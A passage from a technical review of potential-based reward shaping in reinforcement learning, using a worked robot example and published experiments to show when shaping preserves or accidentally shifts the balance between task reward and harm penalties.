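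Even in this exception, a potential cannot change the balance between objectives, because c is positive and v·J(π) therefore ranks policies in the same order as w·J(π). In the case with two options, raising the harm weight from 0.5 to 1 turns the short route's lead of 0.4 into a deficit of 0.1. That would require c = −0.25, but c must be positive.

Return vectors can share a hyperplane in real designs, for instance when one reward term measures a distance in metres and another measures the same distance in feet. Moving weight between the two terms, with the right conversion, does not change the total reward. The vectors also share a hyperplane when a term has the same return under every policy, and changing that term's weight does not affect the ranking.

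The result on lotteries shows the converse, that two rewards which give the same preferences between all lotteries of runs differ only by a rescaling and a potential on the moves the agent can reach. A reweighting that changes the ratio of the weights therefore changes at least one of these preferences, unless the return vectors all lie in one hyperplane.

### Comparing returns before and after a change

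One way to check whether a new reward is equivalent to the old one is to estimate the expected returns of a few policies that behave quite differently, under both rewards, and compare the differences in return between policies. Potential-based shaping leaves every difference unchanged, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same positive number. If the differences change by different factors, the rewards are not equivalent.

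These are the results for the robot, starting from a harm weight of 0.5:

| New reward | Short minus long | Long minus ending | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | 8.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Potential of −100 in the harmful state | 0.4 | 8.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Both weights doubled | 0.8 | 16.2 | 2 and 2 |
| Harm weight of 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Harm weight of 1 | −0.1 | 8.1 | −0.25 and 1 |
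| Bonus of 1 per move nearer the goal | −0.41 | 10.81 | about −1 and 1.3 |

If the factors are unequal, the reward has changed, but the balance changes only if a different policy becomes the best one. This happens in the last two rows, where the first difference is negative.

When only the weights on n reward terms change, n + 1 policies are enough to test equivalence, provided that their return vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane. If every difference in total return between these policies changes by the same positive factor c, then v = cw, so the two sets of weights are proportional. For a bonus of unknown form, a finite set of policies can show that two reward functions are not equivalent but cannot prove that they are. The return estimates also need enough runs to detect the smallest gap that matters, which is 0.2 for the weight of 0.7.

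The returns must use the agent's own discount factor. Training logs often show undiscounted sums of rewards, which can make harmless shaping look like a reweighting. With the potential of −100, the shaping rewards on the short route are −90 and then 100. Their undiscounted sum is 10, while the long route's is 0, so shaping would seem to add an incentive to enter the harmful state.

A designer who has the bonus's formula can sometimes check whether the bonus comes from a potential without running any policies. Jenner and colleagues compare the bonus along two paths of two moves each, with the same start and end states. In a grid, one path might go right and then up, and the other up and then right. If the discounted totals differ, the bonus does not come from a potential. Equal totals on all such pairs do not always prove that it does, but they do if, after any two different first moves from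 a state, the agent can reach a common state with one more move.

### Converting a bonus so that it preserves the optimum

Many useful bonuses, such as a reward for following a teacher's advice about which action to take or for visiting unfamiliar places, are easy to state but hard to express through a potential. Several methods therefore take an arbitrary bonus and adjust it so that the optimal policies stay the same. A safety penalty adjusted this way cannot change which policies are optimal, even if a designer added it for that purpose.

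If the harm weight is 0.5 and we add a penalty of 0.5 for entering the harmful state, with no other change to the reward, the harm weight is effectively 1 and the robot takes the long route.

Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed one of these conversions in 2015. The agent reverses the sign of the advice and learns a potential Φ(s, a) of state and action from it, as it would learn ordinary action values. The shaping reward is the difference between successive potentials. They claimed that the method is policy-invariant if the potential starts at zero, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that it isn't. The shaping lowers each action's value by that action's current potential, not its initial one, and the current potential differs between actions. The original argument holds only for the first state and action of a run.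 Harutyunyan co-authored the correction, so the dispute seems to be settled.

The learning rule for the potential shows how much of the advice gets through. Once the potential has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The shaping reward now equals the raw advice, so the safety penalty would move the robot to the long route, just as it would without the conversion.

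Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw in a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even when the agent explored more. A corrected version, which adds the current potential back when the agent chooses an action, found it. But with good advice, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

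Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent separately learns each action's value under the base reward and under the advice. It chooses actions by the sum of the two values, with a weight on the advice that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. In the small grid, PIES recovered from the bad advice, and it learned faster than the unadvised agent in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. If PIES were applied to the safety penalty, the robot would prefer the long route at first. Once the weight fell below 0.8, the weighted penalty would be smaller than the short route's advantage of 0.4, and the robot would prefer the short route again.

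*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* converts a bonus by taking it back later. Its basic method, PBIM, gives the agent the bonus as usual until the last move of a run, then subtracts the discounted total. A penalty is a negative bonus, so subtracting it adds reward at the end. The robot loses 0.5 when it enters the harmful state and receives 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 when it reaches the goal, which is worth 0.5 after discounting. The short route's total therefore returns to 8.5.

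The method works for decisions in the middle of a run because the amount it still has to subtract depends only on past bonuses, which later actions cannot change. This holds only if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment" rewards, which measure how much an agent's future actions can affect its future states, generally do not.

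Generalized reward matching (GRM), from the same paper, lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward, in one piece or in several. Every bonus must be subtracted in full, and never before the agent receives it. Subtracting all the bonuses at the end gives PBIM, and subtracting each one immediately leaves no bonus at all. The paper proves that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimum.

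PBIM waits until the last move to subtract the bonuses because this makes it harder for the agent to learn that they add nothing in the long run. If the bonuses are usually positive, however, the agent takes a large loss on the last move and may at first learn to avoid states near the end of a run. A variant of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from each bonus to reduce this effect.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, argue that full repayment is stricter than necessary. Their method, ADOPS, lets a bonus change the differences between actions as long as the best actions stay tied and all others stay below them. They prove that some bonuses of this kind cannot be written in potential-based form. They also report that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, ADOPS improved on an unconverted exploration bonus,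 while PBIM, GRM and PIES did not.

In its ideal form, ADOPS uses the exact value of every action under the base reward and under the bonus, and it corrects the bonus only where the optimum would otherwise change. With the safety penalty, the short route is worth 8, which is 0.1 less than the long route. But the short route is optimal for the base reward, so ADOPS has to keep it ahead. Its only correction is a penalty of slightly more than 0.1 on the first move of the long, harmless route, so the robot still takes the short route and does harm.

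In practice, ADOPS relies on neural networks' estimates of these values, so errors in the estimates can make its corrections wrong. A softmax robot would also respond to the smaller gap between the routes and choose them about equally often. But ADOPS, PIES, PBIM and GRM are all designed to stop an added reward from changing which policy is optimal, and a safety penalty has to change that to be effective. To get the robot to end up on the long route, the designer has to leave the penalty in the reward unconverted, where it acts as a higher harm weight.

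## Conditions under which an added potential does shift the balance

What looks like potential-based shaping can still change the robot's route. The proof of policy invariance relies on the shaping rewards cancelling over a run. They cancel only if the run ends at zero potential, the shaping uses the robot's discount factor, the potential depends only on the state, and each state's potential is the same when the robot arrives as when it leaves. A small coding mistake can break any of these conditions.

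### Runs that end at a non-zero potential

Over a run of T moves, the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). No policy affects the starting potential, but the policy does determine where the run ends and after how many moves. Suppose the designer gives the goal a potential of 2 and leaves every other potential at zero. The short route then keeps a leftover of 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The long route takes one more move, so it keeps only 0.729 × 2 = 1.458. With a harm weight of w, the totals are

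Short route: 9 − w + 1.62 = 10.62 − w

Long route: 8.1 + 1.458 = 9.558

Shaping raises the harm weight at which the robot switches from the short route to the long one from 0.9 to 1.062. At a harm weight of 1, the unshaped robot takes the long route, which scores 8.1 against 8 for the short one. The shaped robot takes the short route, which scores 9.62 against 9.558 for the long one, and does one unit of harm.

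In this example, the mistake has the same effect as changing the task weight. The move into the goal now earns 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 on either route, as if the designer had raised the task weight from 1 to 1.18. A potential of −2 at the goal would instead have the effect of lowering the task weight to 0.82, and a robot with a harm weight of 0.8 would switch from the short route to the long one.

When runs can end in several places, the leftover potential can outweigh the base reward. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an agent a choice between two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward but a potential of 1,000. Entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The 1999 paper left the shaping reward undefined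 for moves out of a goal state, where the agent takes no actions anyway. Grześ points out that the goal's potential still matters because it is part of the reward for the move into the goal.

Mannion and colleagues derive the same leftover for each objective separately and warn that it could change which policies dominate which. Suppose the robot's harm term has a potential of −1 at the goal. The short route's return vector becomes (9, −1.81), the long route's becomes (8.1, −0.729), and ending at once stays at (0, 0). Ending at once now has the best score on harm, so it joins the Pareto front. With a harm weight above about 11.1 the robot ends at once, even though the long route does no harm. (The same leftover would distort any fixed limit on the harm term.)

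The simplest repair is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. The robot then loses, on its last move, whatever it has gained from rising potentials. A state where one run stops can still keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

In earlier work, Grześ suggested setting the last shaping reward, rather than the last potential, to zero. He now shows that this only moves the problem back one state. If the harmful state has a potential of −100, the short route's last shaping reward is the 100 that the robot receives for leaving that state. Without this reward, nothing offsets the loss of 90 on entry, and at a harm weight of 0.5 the short route scores −81.5 instead of 8.5.

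Mannion and colleagues consider a different repair more robust. They add a state with zero potential, and every run moves there after its ordinary end. This move has a shaping reward but no base reward. For the robot with a potential of 2 at the goal, that shaping reward is −2, which discounting turns into −1.62 on the short route and −1.458 on the long one. These amounts cancel the leftovers on both routes. The learning algorithm has to include the extra move in its updates, or the robot never receives the correction.

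Designers can easily overlook time limits. Suppose every run stops after two moves, and the last stop on the long route has a potential of 10. The long route earns no task reward within the limit, but it keeps a leftover of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. At a harm weight of 1 the short route earns 8, so the shaped robot sets off on the long route and never arrives. This is a mistake if the limit is part of the task. But if the limit only keeps training runs short, the leftover here equals what the robot would have earned by continuing. Some planning programs that look only a limited number of moves ahead use this effect deliberately. Bahrpeyma describes one that uses the potential to represent rewards beyond that horizon.

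Adding a constant to every reward has the same fault, because it is equivalent to adding a potential that is not zero at the goal. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, that potential is 10. The short route loses 1.9 and the long route 2.71, so the switching weight rises from 0.9 to 1.71. If the potential were zero at the goal, the last move would lose 10 instead of 1, and each route would lose 10 in total. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that Sun and co-authors' published analysis of constant reward shifts omits the condition that the potential be zero at the goal.

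### Shaping with a different discount factor

Programmers often write a progress reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping with a discount factor of 1. If the agent discounts its rewards at 0.9, the terms no longer cancel. Suppose the potential is −100 in the harmful state and zero elsewhere. The robot loses 100 on entering that state and gains 100 on leaving it one move later, which discounting reduces to 90. The short route therefore has a net shaping reward of −10. At a harm weight of 0.5, its total falls from 8.5 to −1.5, so the robot takes the long route, which still scores 8.1.

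An experimenter who made this mistake would see a robot that reliably avoids harm after the addition of a safety potential. The result looks like a counterexample to the theorem, but the robot is responding to an ordinary penalty. Write δ for the discount factor in the shaping and γ for the agent's. For a run of T moves that ends at zero potential, the shaping rewards add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (δ − γ) Σₜ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁)

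The second part adds to the reward a fraction δ − γ of the potential of every state the agent enters. This is a weak form of direct shaping, which adds the full potential Φ. Here the fraction is 0.1, so each arrival in the harmful state reduces the reward by a further 10, in effect raising the harm weight from 0.5 to 10.5.

The direction of the change depends on which discount factor is larger. Suppose the designer writes the shaping correctly for γ = 0.9 and later raises the agent's γ to 0.99 without updating the shaping code. Entering the harmful state still subtracts 90 from the return, but leaving it now adds 99, so passing through adds a net 9. At a harm weight of 1, the long route has the higher return without shaping, 9.801 against 8.9. With the mismatched shaping, the short route has the higher return, 17.9 against 9.801, so a potential meant to mark danger leads the robot to do more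 harm.

Potentials unrelated to safety cause the same problem. The distance potential used earlier adds 3 to both routes when the discount factors match, but with δ = 1 it adds 2.9 to the short route and 2.71 to the long one. This difference of 0.19 makes a robot with a harm weight of 1 choose the short route, which totals 10.9 against 10.81 for the long one.

Recent work on automatic reward design often leaves out the discount factor. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had large language models write reward functions for agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. The agents discounted at 0.99, but nothing required the generated functions to apply a matching discount, and some could include other penalties, such as one for standing still. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the functions are policy-invariant.

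Wang and colleagues also discuss bonuses that the agent can earn only once, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. They say such a bonus can still change which runs the agent prefers. One can read it as a potential that is 0.2 higher once the agent has the key, with δ = 1 and nothing subtracted at the end of the run.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential on states cannot directly express advice such as "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended shaping in 2003 to potentials that depend on both the state and the action:

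F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms still telescope, but they now leave −Φ(s₀, a₀). This remainder can differ between policies because the agent chooses its first action a₀, though not its starting state s₀.

Suppose the designer sets Φ(start, short) = 1 to recommend the short route and leaves every other potential at zero. The first move on the short route loses 1, and no later move restores it. At a harm weight of 0.5, the short route scores 7.5 and the long route 8.1, so the robot takes the long route, contrary to the advice.

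This does not make action-dependent potentials useless, because the agent can add them back when it acts, as in the corrected advice method of Behboudian and colleagues. The values with and without shaping are related by

Q*′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The added potential lowers the value of each action by that action's own Φ(s, a), so the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q*′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). For the short route this gives 7.5 + 1 = 8.5, and the robot takes it again. The agent must also use this rule to pick the next action a′ when it updates its values.

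The correction belongs in the program's action-selection step. An algorithm that adjusts a policy directly to raise its total reward may have no such step. Trained on these rewards, it would favour the long route, which has the higher shaped return of 8.1. Whether an uncorrected potential changes the choice depends on the gap between the actions. At a harm weight of 0.5, the short route leads by 0.4, so the potential of the short first move must exceed that of the long one by more than 0.4 to reverse the choice.

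### Potentials that change during training

Designers often revise a potential as they learn more about the task, or train a model that does so automatically. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can be safe. If t is the time at which the agent is in state s, and t′ the time at which it reaches s′, the shaping reward has to be

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

When the agent leaves a state, it must lose the same potential it gained on arriving there. A program can ensure this by storing that potential at arrival and reusing it at departure. The total is then −Φ(s₀, t₀), where t₀ is the time when the run starts. The starting potential may differ between runs, but for any given run it is the same whichever policy the agent follows.

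Suppose the harmful state has a potential of 0 when the robot enters it. A sensor then reports damage, and the program lowers the potential to −100 before the robot leaves. If the program uses the new potential when the robot leaves, the robot receives 100 for leaving without having lost anything on entry. After discounting, the short route gains 90, so a robot with a harm weight of 1 would score 98 on the short route and 8.1 on the long one. If the potential had instead changed from −100 to 0, the short route would have lost 90.

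Many modern algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and learn from each of them repeatedly, so the stored shaping rewards go out of date when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating them. Recomputing only the arrival term of each stored move mixes an old potential with a new one and breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives ordinary potential-based shaping for as long as that potential stays in use. Each change of potential then gives the learner a differently shaped problem with the same optimal policies, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will learn these problems reliably.

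In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a vision language model's judgments about which of two images shows a state closer to the goal. After each revision of the potential, they recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer. They also set the potential to zero in every terminal state, because a learned potential would not do this by itself. Reaching the goal earns 1, so they keep all potentials below 0.9 to ensure that the last move still has a positive reward after the previous state's potential is subtracted.

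A potential that changes over time also needs a limit on its size. In a run that never ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears only if the potential grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. Suppose the robot can wait at the start, where the potential begins at 10 and is divided by 0.9 after every move. Waiting then has a shaping reward of zero, because 0.9 times the next potential equals the current one. Leaving has a discounted shaping reward of −10, no matter when the robot leaves. At a harm weight of 0.5, both routes and ending at once have negative totals, so the robot waits forever. Keeping the potential within fixed bounds prevents this.

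### Why an accidental shift is hard to control

These cases are consistent with the theorem. In each one, the added reward had different totals for different policies, so it was no longer policy-invariant and could shift the balance. A designer might still be tempted to keep a mistake that happens to reduce harm, such as the discount mismatch that reduced the short route's total reward by 10.

That penalty depends on details unrelated to harm. If crossing the harmful state took two moves instead of one, the penalty would be 19, even with the same unit of harm. If the agent and the shaping later both used a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would vanish. The leftover at the goal is just as unreliable, because it depends on how long each route takes and on the sign of a potential that the designer may have chosen for convenience. Raising the harm weight from 0.5 to 10.5 has the same effect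 on this robot as the original mismatch, and it applies the penalty per unit of harm, however long the crossing takes.

### Finding the fault in a training log

A designer can detect most of these faults by logging the shaping rewards separately from the base reward and computing their discounted sum for each completed run, using the agent's own γ. If the state potential is correct, this sum is −Φ(s₀) on every run. The starting potential is zero in all the cases below, so every sum should be zero.

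| Shaping | Short route | Long route | End at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with −100 in the harmful state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential of 2 at the goal | 1.62 | 1.458 | 0 |
| Shaping discount of 1, with −100 in the harmful state | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ(start, short) = 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful state revised from 0 to −100 before departure | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The log should record the rewards exactly as the learning algorithm receives them, since rescaling them during training can also break the cancellation. It should also cover policies that behave differently from one another, because a robot that always takes the long route would reveal only one of the four faults in the table.

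One way to look for a terminal fault is to record the potential used for the last state of each run, separately for success, failure and time limits. Any non-zero value is a fault, and that value multiplied by γᵀ should account for the unexpected part of the total.

A constant potential reveals a mismatch between the shaping discount and the agent's discount. If Φ is 1 in every state except terminal ones and the agent uses γ = 0.9, each move before the last should have a shaping reward of −0.1. If the logged shaping reward is 0 instead, the shaping uses a discount of 1.

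With action-dependent potentials, unequal totals are normal, so the designer instead has to check whether the action with the highest learned value in each state is still the best after adding the potential back. If it is not, and the program still chooses that action, the potential may have changed the policy.

When the potential changes over time, the value used on arrival in each state should exactly match the value used on the next departure, including for consecutive moves drawn from the replay buffer after an update. Freezing the potential for a few runs is another check, because a discrepancy that disappears must come from changes to the potential. If all these checks pass and the shaped robot still takes a different route from the unshaped one, it may not have finished learning.

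## What training experiments show about shaping and competing objectives

The invariance proofs describe agents that have finished learning, but real training always stops after a finite time. When a single agent learned a small table of values, potential-based shaping changed how fast it learned but not which trade-offs it ended up with. Results have been less clear for groups of agents and agents with neural networks, in some cases because the shaping was not strictly potential-based.

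### A submarine with two objectives

Mannion and colleagues tested their proof on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem for agents with two objectives. The agent steers a submarine from the top left corner of a grid with 10 rows and 11 columns. The grid has ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. Every move has a time penalty of 1. A run ends when the submarine reaches a treasure or has made 1,000 moves. The nearest treasure is one move away and worth 1, and the most valuable is 19 moves away and worth 124. The Pareto front has ten points, one for the quickest route to each treasure.

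The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state and updates the estimate after each move. They trained on a weighted sum of time and treasure, with 100 evenly spaced weight settings. Mannion and colleagues ran this training 30 times without shaping, 30 times with a good potential and 30 times with a poor one. The good potential was highest near the rich treasures, and its shaping was applied only to the treasure term. The poor potential drew the submarine to the upper right corner, far from any treasure, and its shaping was applied to the weighted sum.

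To compare the results, they pooled the policies from all 100 weights, removed the dominated ones and computed the hypervolume of the rest. With two objectives, each policy's return vector is a point, and it forms a rectangle with a fixed reference point that is worse on both objectives. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. The reference point was 25 moves and no treasure. The policy that fetches the richest treasure takes 6 fewer moves and collects 124 more treasure, so its rectangle covers 6 × 124 = 744. The policy that takes the nearest treasure adds a strip 18 moves wide and 1 high, for a total of 762.

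| Training | Original version: policies (hypervolume) | Convex version: policies (hypervolume) |
|---|---|---|
| True Pareto front | 10 (1155) | 10 (2166) |
| No shaping | 2 (762) | 10 (2166) |
| Good potential | 2 (762) | 10 (2166) |
| Poor potential | 2 (762) | 10 (2166) |

In the original version, all three groups of agents ended with the same two policies, one that goes to the nearest treasure and one that goes to the richest. A weighted sum cannot select the other eight policies because their points lie in a dip in the front. The convex version uses different treasure values to remove the dip, and all three groups found all ten policies in it.

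The potentials did affect learning speed: agents learned faster with the good potential than without shaping, and more slowly with the poor one. In the original version, the hypervolume with the good potential also rose above 762 for a while, because the submarine was visiting some of the eight treasures that no weighted sum selects. It fell back to 762 as training continued on the same reward. A designer who had stopped training at the peak would have had a wider choice of trade-offs, and might have credited the potential with creating them.

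### What the pooled policies cannot reveal

The table supports the claim that Mannion and colleagues tested, that shaping does not change the set of Pareto-optimal policies. It is weaker evidence that shaping does not change the balance between objectives at any particular weight, because simply reweighting the objectives would have produced the same table.

If the treasure weight is w and the time weight is 1 − w, the richest treasure beats the nearest one when 123w exceeds 18(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.128. Of the 100 weights, 13 then favour the nearest treasure and 87 the richest. Doubling the value of every treasure lowers the threshold to about 0.068, so 7 weights favour the nearest treasure and 93 the richest. Six of the 100 agents switch from the nearest treasure to the richest, but the pool still contains the same two policies. In the convex version, the same 100 weights would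 still find all ten treasures.

Counting the treasure twice is a realistic mistake here. In the published grid of good potentials, the potential at each treasure's cell equals the treasure's value. If the run ended there, the leftover potential would add that value to the return a second time. The extra final state that Mannion and colleagues recommend prevents this, but the pooled results would look the same without it. Comparing the shaped and unshaped policies at each weight would show whether the treasure was counted twice.

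### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora's result on starting values explains why the potentials changed the course of learning and not its end. It follows from the learning rule.

After a move from state s to state s′ with action a and reward r, Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With shaping, the bracket becomes

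r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it can go inside the maximum, and Φ(s) can join Q(s, a):

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the update of an unshaped agent whose table contains Q + Φ. If the unshaped agent starts with its table higher by Φ(s) in every state, and both agents make the same move, both tables change by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays at Φ(s). It is the same for all actions in a state, so the two agents rank the actions identically. Given the same random draws, they behave identically from the first move to the last. (Final states need a value and a potential of zero.)

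In Deep Sea Treasure, then, the good potential amounted to starting the table with higher values near the rich treasures. But with the learning rate of 0.1 in these experiments, each update keeps nine tenths of the old estimate, so after 44 updates less than 1 per cent of an action's own starting value remains.

This helps only with actions that the agent keeps trying. In Mannion and colleagues' experiments, the probability of a random action was 0.998 to the power of the episode number, so it fell to about 14 per cent by episode 1,000 and 0.25 per cent by episode 3,000. If an agent still greatly underestimates an action's value by then, it may never try the action often enough to correct the estimate. A bad potential or bad starting values can cause this. The submarine's table started with a treasure value of 125 everywhere, higher than any real treasure, so untried actions looked attractive.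 That probably helped the agents with the poor potential to recover.

A first guess can also have a permanent effect when routes tie. When all the weight is on treasure and there is no discounting, a 19-move route and a 500-move route to the richest treasure are equally good. A potential can influence which one the agent settles on, and therefore how long it takes. Pooling hides this effect too, because the slower route is dominated and drops out.

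### Generators that learn together

Mannion and colleagues also studied a power station with ten generators that has to meet hourly demand at low fuel cost and low emissions. Nine learning agents each set the output of one generator, and the tenth makes up any shortfall. All nine agents receive the same reward, a weighted sum of cost, emissions and a penalty for breaking the tenth generator's operating limits. Each agent's potential depends on its own generator's output. The "high" potential was meant to encourage high output from all nine generators, the "low" potential low output from all nine, and the "mixed" potential low output from four and high output from the other five.

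In the version that runs without a break, the weights stayed fixed, with cost and emissions weighted equally. The agents learned for 240,000 simulated hours, and Mannion and colleagues then measured the next 240,000. These are the averages of 30 runs:

| Potential | Cost (billion dollars) | Emissions (billion pounds) | Cost + 10 × emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27.54 | 3.893 | 66.5 |
| Mixed | 27.97 | 3.820 | 66.2 |
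| None | 28.24 | 4.060 | 68.8 |
| Low | 29.59 | 5.681 | 86.4 |

The high potential gave the lowest cost and the mixed potential the lowest emissions, and both differences were statistically significant. The weights were the same throughout, so the choice of potential changed the balance the agents reached. Mannion and colleagues call this the first empirical evidence that a potential can lead agents to favour one objective over another. They suggest that designers might use potentials to express a user's preferences.

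This does not contradict the theorem, because a group of learners can get stuck where a single learner would not. Researchers usually expect such a group to settle in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But there may be several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the agents find.

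Suppose two agents each run a generator and share one reward, the negative of the sum of cost and emissions. If both burn gas, the cost is 4 and the emissions are 2, so the reward is −6. If both burn coal, the cost is 2 and the emissions are 5, so the reward is −7. If they burn different fuels, the cost and emissions are both 5, so the reward is −10. Both burning gas and both burning coal are equilibria, since an agent that switches alone lowers the reward to −10. A potential that steers both agents towards coal early on may leave them there. A single agent controlling both generators would choose gas with any potential.

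The last column of the table multiplies emissions by 10 before weighting them, as the power station's reward does. A lower total there means a higher reward, leaving aside the limit penalty, for which the study gives no separate figures. The total is 31 per cent higher with the low potential than with the mixed one, and 4 per cent higher without shaping. Those agents were maximising the same reward but settled on worse answers, like the two generators that burn coal. The totals for the high and mixed potentials are within half a per cent of each other, so these potentials led the agents to different balances with about the same reward. A designer who uses a potential to favour one of two such balances is relying on where the agents happen to settle, because the potential does not change how the balances rank under the reward.

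A second study used demand that repeats in separate 24-hour runs and tested five settings of the weights. The high and mixed potentials again did better than no shaping, and the low potential did worse. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues likewise warn in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an unsuitable potential can leave a group of agents with worse joint policies than no shaping. For a single agent that stores its values in a table, an unsuitable potential risks only slower learning.

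### Priorities written into a potential

In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) used a potential to prioritize safety over reaching a target, and reaching the target over comfort. The theorem seems to rule out using a potential for this purpose.

In one of their tasks, a simulated car has to complete a lap. It has one safety rule, which is never to hit a wall. It also has five comfort rules: keep to the centre, stay above a minimum speed, stay below a maximum speed, steer gently and send smooth commands. Each rule has a score between 0 and 1 in each state. The safety score is either 0 or 1, and the others vary continuously. The potential is

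Ψ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × (sum of the comfort scores)

Comfort can add up to 5 to the potential near the end of a lap. It adds nothing at the start, because the target score is still zero, and in a crash the whole potential is zero.

The base reward is much simpler. The car receives 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. A crash ends the run before the car can earn the reward, so the base reward encourages safety even without the potential. It does not include comfort.

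Berducci and colleagues add Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) to this reward and state that the optimal policy stays the same when there is no discounting. One weakness in this guarantee is that their definition of Ψ makes no exception for final states. Without discounting, a car that starts safely at Ψ = 1 would receive a total shaping reward of −1 if it crashes. If it completes the lap, it would receive 1 when every comfort score ends at zero and 6 when every score ends at 1, compared with a base reward of 1 for the lap.

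Second, they trained with a discount factor of 0.99 but used a factor of 1 in the shaping. As with the two-route robot, this mismatch gives the agent a small fraction of the potential of every state it enters. Suppose two cars finish in 100 moves at the same final potential, but one keeps its potential 1 higher at every step in between. That car receives about 0.63 more in discounted shaping rewards, while the base reward for finishing is only 0.37 after discounting. So the agents were in effect training on a reward that did include comfort.

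Berducci and colleagues compared the method with several other rewards on five simulated tasks. This table gives the percentage of test runs that were both safe and successful, for their method, for a weighted sum that gives safety the largest weight, and for the reward that experts had designed for each task:

| Task | Hierarchical potential | Weighted sum | Expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 73 | 75 | 74 |
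| Following another car | 99 | 81 | 97 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91 | 91 | 72 |
| Two-legged walking | 96 | 43 | 99 |
| Walking over obstacles | 85 | 3 | 29 |

The hierarchy did no better than the weighted sum at driving a lap or at landing, and moderately better at following another car. Its largest advantage was on the walking tasks, where most agents with a weighted sum fell over. An agent that cannot walk has not made a trade-off between safety and progress, so this advantage more likely came from faster learning. The hierarchy did not always produce the safest agents. On the landing task, 98 per cent of runs with the expert reward were safe, against 91 per cent with the hierarchical potential.

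The comfort results are harder to explain by faster learning. Berducci and colleagues removed the comfort rules from the potential, left the rest of the reward unchanged, and trained again. The balance between objectives changed substantially. With the rules, the car sent smooth commands 70 per cent of the time and kept below the maximum speed 99 per cent of the time, compared with 32 and 36 per cent without them. It kept above the minimum speed less often with the rules, 48 per cent of the time compared with 89 per cent. The walking robot held its body at a comfortable angle 80 per cent of the time with the rules and 33 per cent without.

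If the shaping had been strictly policy-invariant, comfort could have improved because training stopped before the agents reached the optimum, or because the comfort rules broke ties between equally good policies. Without discounting, every policy that is certain to complete the lap is equally good, but the discounting used in training breaks most of those ties in favour of fast laps, which fits the high speeds of the cars that trained without comfort rules. The leftover potential and the discount mismatch could also explain the gains, without unfinished learning or ties. The comparisons cannot show which explanation is right, because none of the agents trained on the base reward alone. The most informative addition would be a version with a matching discount factor and zero final potentials. If its comfort gains shrank with longer training, they would have come from unfinished learning,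 and if they were small from the start, the original gains would have come from the mismatch.

A year later, Berducci and Grosu (2022), from the same group in Vienna, used constraints instead of the potential to handle safety in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Each safety rule has a cost of 1 when the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise. The user sets a constraint budget for each cost, which limits the discounted probability of failure. The target still provides the only base reward, and the hierarchical potential is still used to speed up learning. Runs now end in a separate final state.

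Berducci and Grosu give the example of a cart that has to carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle. The cart must tilt the pole to get underneath, which is uncomfortable and risks dropping it. The user now chooses a number for how much of that risk is acceptable, and the potential only has to help the cart find the manoeuvre. Berducci and Grosu also require their algorithm to avoid, with high probability, returning a policy that performs below a set threshold, which a potential does not guarantee.

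### A perfect potential and an imperfect learner

Wiewiora's equivalence applies to agents that store their value estimates in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update in one state also changes the estimates in others, and one cannot simply add Φ(s) to its initial values. Shaping still leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but the network is not guaranteed to find them, with or without shaping.

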